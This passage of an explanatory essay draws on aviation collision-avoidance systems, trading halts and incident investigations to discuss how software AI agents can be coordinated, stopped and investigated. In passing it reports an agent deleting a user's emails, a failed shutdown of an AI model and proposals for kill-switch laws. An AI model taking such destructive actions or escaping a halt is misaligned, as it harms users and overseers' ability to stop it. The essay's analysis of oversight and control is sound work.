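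Regulators and exchanges can adjust these rules because they record what happens under them. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, compared pauses and clearly erroneous trades before and after the plan began, and the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* breaks down the pauses by time of day and type of security. A company choosing a threshold for its agents has far less public data.

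### Announcing a change to other operators

A trading halt reaches every participant through the exchange, and a pilot can announce a resolution advisory (RA) by radio. Software agents have no common channel, and an operator that takes control without telling the other participants can cause confusion even after handing control back.

In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais describe a real case from July 2011. An unmanned aircraft was flying itself to a point called alpha when it began to rain. A safety pilot took over using a switch that the aircraft's software could not detect, and happened to fly over alpha while trying to land. The software registered that the aircraft had reached alpha and moved on to the next phase of its plan. When the rain stopped, the pilot handed back control and the aircraft set off for the next point, beta. The crew had expected it to resume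 the flight to alpha, so they thought it had malfunctioned and began to panic.

Pizziol and colleagues suggest that the operators make such decisions jointly or that one inform the other. They add that informing a person is less reliable, because the person may miss or misread the message. Software offers a stronger option. While one operator holds a lock on a record, the database rejects everyone else's changes, even if they missed a message. An agent that crashes may leave its lock in place, so designers often make locks expire. A slow agent may then still be working when its lock expires, so the database must reject its late changes too.

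An outage at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 involved a late change of this kind. Vaccaro explains in SiliconANGLE that one automated system was applying an old configuration after a delay, while another had applied a newer one and was deleting old ones. The delayed system overwrote the newer configuration with the old one just as the cleanup deleted the old one. A check that rejects any change based on an outdated version at the moment of writing is meant to prevent this. Databases have long offered such checks, but the checks protect only the systems that use them.

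### Agents with different owners

TCAS units can coordinate with one short message because there are only two directions, up and down, and the aircraft should always take opposite ones. Katz and colleagues show how quickly coordination gets harder when aircraft can also turn. Two aircraft should turn in opposite directions if one is overtaking the other, but in the same direction if they meet head-on. When their paths cross, the best combination is less clear. The version of ACAS X for larger unmanned aircraft needs a separate table to work out which message to send. Software agents can take far more kinds of action, and nobody could prepare a table for all of them.

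ACAS X also has a method for encounters with several aircraft. It scores each order it could give against each aircraft separately, then chooses the order whose worst score is highest. A company could use a similar method for its own agents if it could score an action's effect on each service. Agents with different owners are harder to coordinate because the owners may disagree about what counts as a good score.

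In a hypothetical case, a shop's agent moves a delivery to Tuesday because the warehouse is closed on Monday. The carrier's agent moves it back because the Monday route is cheaper. Each agent treats the other's change as a mistake and corrects it. If they make one change every ten seconds, they will make 360 in an hour, and the customer may get an email about each one. A person would probably call the carrier after the second change.

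Vaccaro describes the same difficulty from an engineer's point of view. An agent that finds an unexpected change can't reliably tell whether another operator made it deliberately, so leaving it or reversing it could be wrong. If the carrier's agent didn't know that the warehouse was closed, the two agents have what Pizziol and colleagues call a knowledge conflict, and attaching a reason to each change would help. If the carrier knows and still insists on Monday, the goals are incompatible. Pizziol and colleagues call this a logical conflict, and more information won't resolve it. The companies need to agree on a precedence rule, perhaps in their contract, because they have no common manager to decide.

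Automatic reversal could easily make this scenario worse. TCAS tracks the other aircraft and gives its crew time to comply before reversing an RA, and ACAS X penalizes each reversal. The shop could use both ideas by having its agent wait an hour before undoing someone else's change and ask a person before undoing the same change twice. Even in aviation, there is little evidence of how well reversals work.

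Woods argues more broadly that designers should plan and test for joint activity, meaning work in which several people and machines depend on each other. In the 18 aviation cases, automated systems sometimes counteracted the crew's attempts to recover or hid another system's misbehavior. Because systems were connected, an apparent backup could fail along with what it was backing up. Crews could also be unsure who or what had authority over a function. The cases all come from incidents and accidents, so they don't show how often automation causes these problems, but they involve professional crews and carefully tested equipment.

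Among other measures, Woods recommends showing people what each machine is likely to do next, keeping spare capacity for surprises, and testing how well agents work together when something interrupts them. In the invented scenario, a company that tested its delivery agent alone would find nothing wrong. To find the problem, the company would have to run the agent against a simulated carrier that kept moving the date. Woods also reports that in one study, AI explanations did not improve how well people and machines performed together, so adding reasons to a log may not be enough.

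### One rule for everyone

A pilot can rely on the other crew to follow the same precedence rule because governments apply it to nearly every large aircraft. According to Katz and colleagues, the International Civil Aviation Organization requires TCAS on aircraft that have more than 19 seats or weigh more than 5,700 kilograms. The United States introduced its requirement after major collisions over California in 1978 and 1986. Governments register aircraft and license pilots, so they know whom to regulate. But anyone with a computer can run an agent, as Yue did, and move it to a different model the next day.

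*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that American lawmakers were trying to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August 2026. Requiring developers to be able to halt their models could help when a model runs in the developer's own data centre. It would have done little for Yue unless the developer could have found her session and stopped it within a few minutes.

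The trading rules suggest that a common rule would be more practical if it applied to the services agents use. The SEC regulates the brokers that give trading programs access to the market, rather than every such program. Payment services and cloud hosts are in a similar position for agents, and some already delay deletions or hold an agent's refunds for approval. If they all had to offer the same way to stop an agent, a company could halt one that used five services without learning five procedures. The rule would need to cover many more kinds of action than trading shares, though, and an agent could still do harm through services that the rule left out.

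Shared rules also have to keep working when the technology changes, as the TCAS coordination messages did when ACAS X arrived. A standard stop signal for agents would likewise have to stay compatible across companies that update their software every few weeks.

### Who investigates

The BFU's investigators had no stake in the reputation of Skyguide or either airline, and their report gave regulators a detailed account of what each person knew and when. Public records of agent incidents are much less detailed, as Yue's case shows. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-written summary, says that hundreds of emails were lost. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), created almost four months after the event, says that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. Yue's explanation, as Willison quotes it, gives no number. These databases help people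 find incidents, but nobody examined the computer or interviewed the developers for them.

AI developers mostly investigate themselves. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes a plan under which OpenAI's own response teams assess the cause, scope and impact of an incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has a section on incident response and disclosure. Much of what outsiders know about September's failed shutdown comes from OpenAI's own report, so the company can be candid. But a company that investigates itself decides how far to look. If Skyguide had investigated the Überlingen collision itself, it might have concentrated on the controller and said less about the managers who had tolerated single-person night shifts.

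The Knight case shows that an outside investigator with legal powers can find evidence that other outsiders can't. Customers and rival firms could see the flood of orders, but they couldn't have known about the 97 emails. The SEC is a less suitable model in one respect. It also punishes the firms it investigates, which gives their employees a reason to say as little as possible. Aviation separates investigation from punishment for this reason, although prosecutors can still bring charges.

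Good investigations are also useful long after the event. Woods summarises an analysis of 18 incidents and accidents, and Luvini and colleagues used the BFU's report to test a monitor more than 20 years after the collision. Comparable work on agents would need a record of the text the model received, the commands it sent, the permissions it had and the exact model version. Investigators couldn't reliably recreate these later, because a model can respond differently to the same text and its developer may have withdrawn it. The records would also contain customers' private data, so an investigating body would need legal authority to see them and a duty to protect them. With that authority, such a body could probably have settled the dispute between PocketOS and its hosting company over whether a customer creating a token could have seen how much access it gave.
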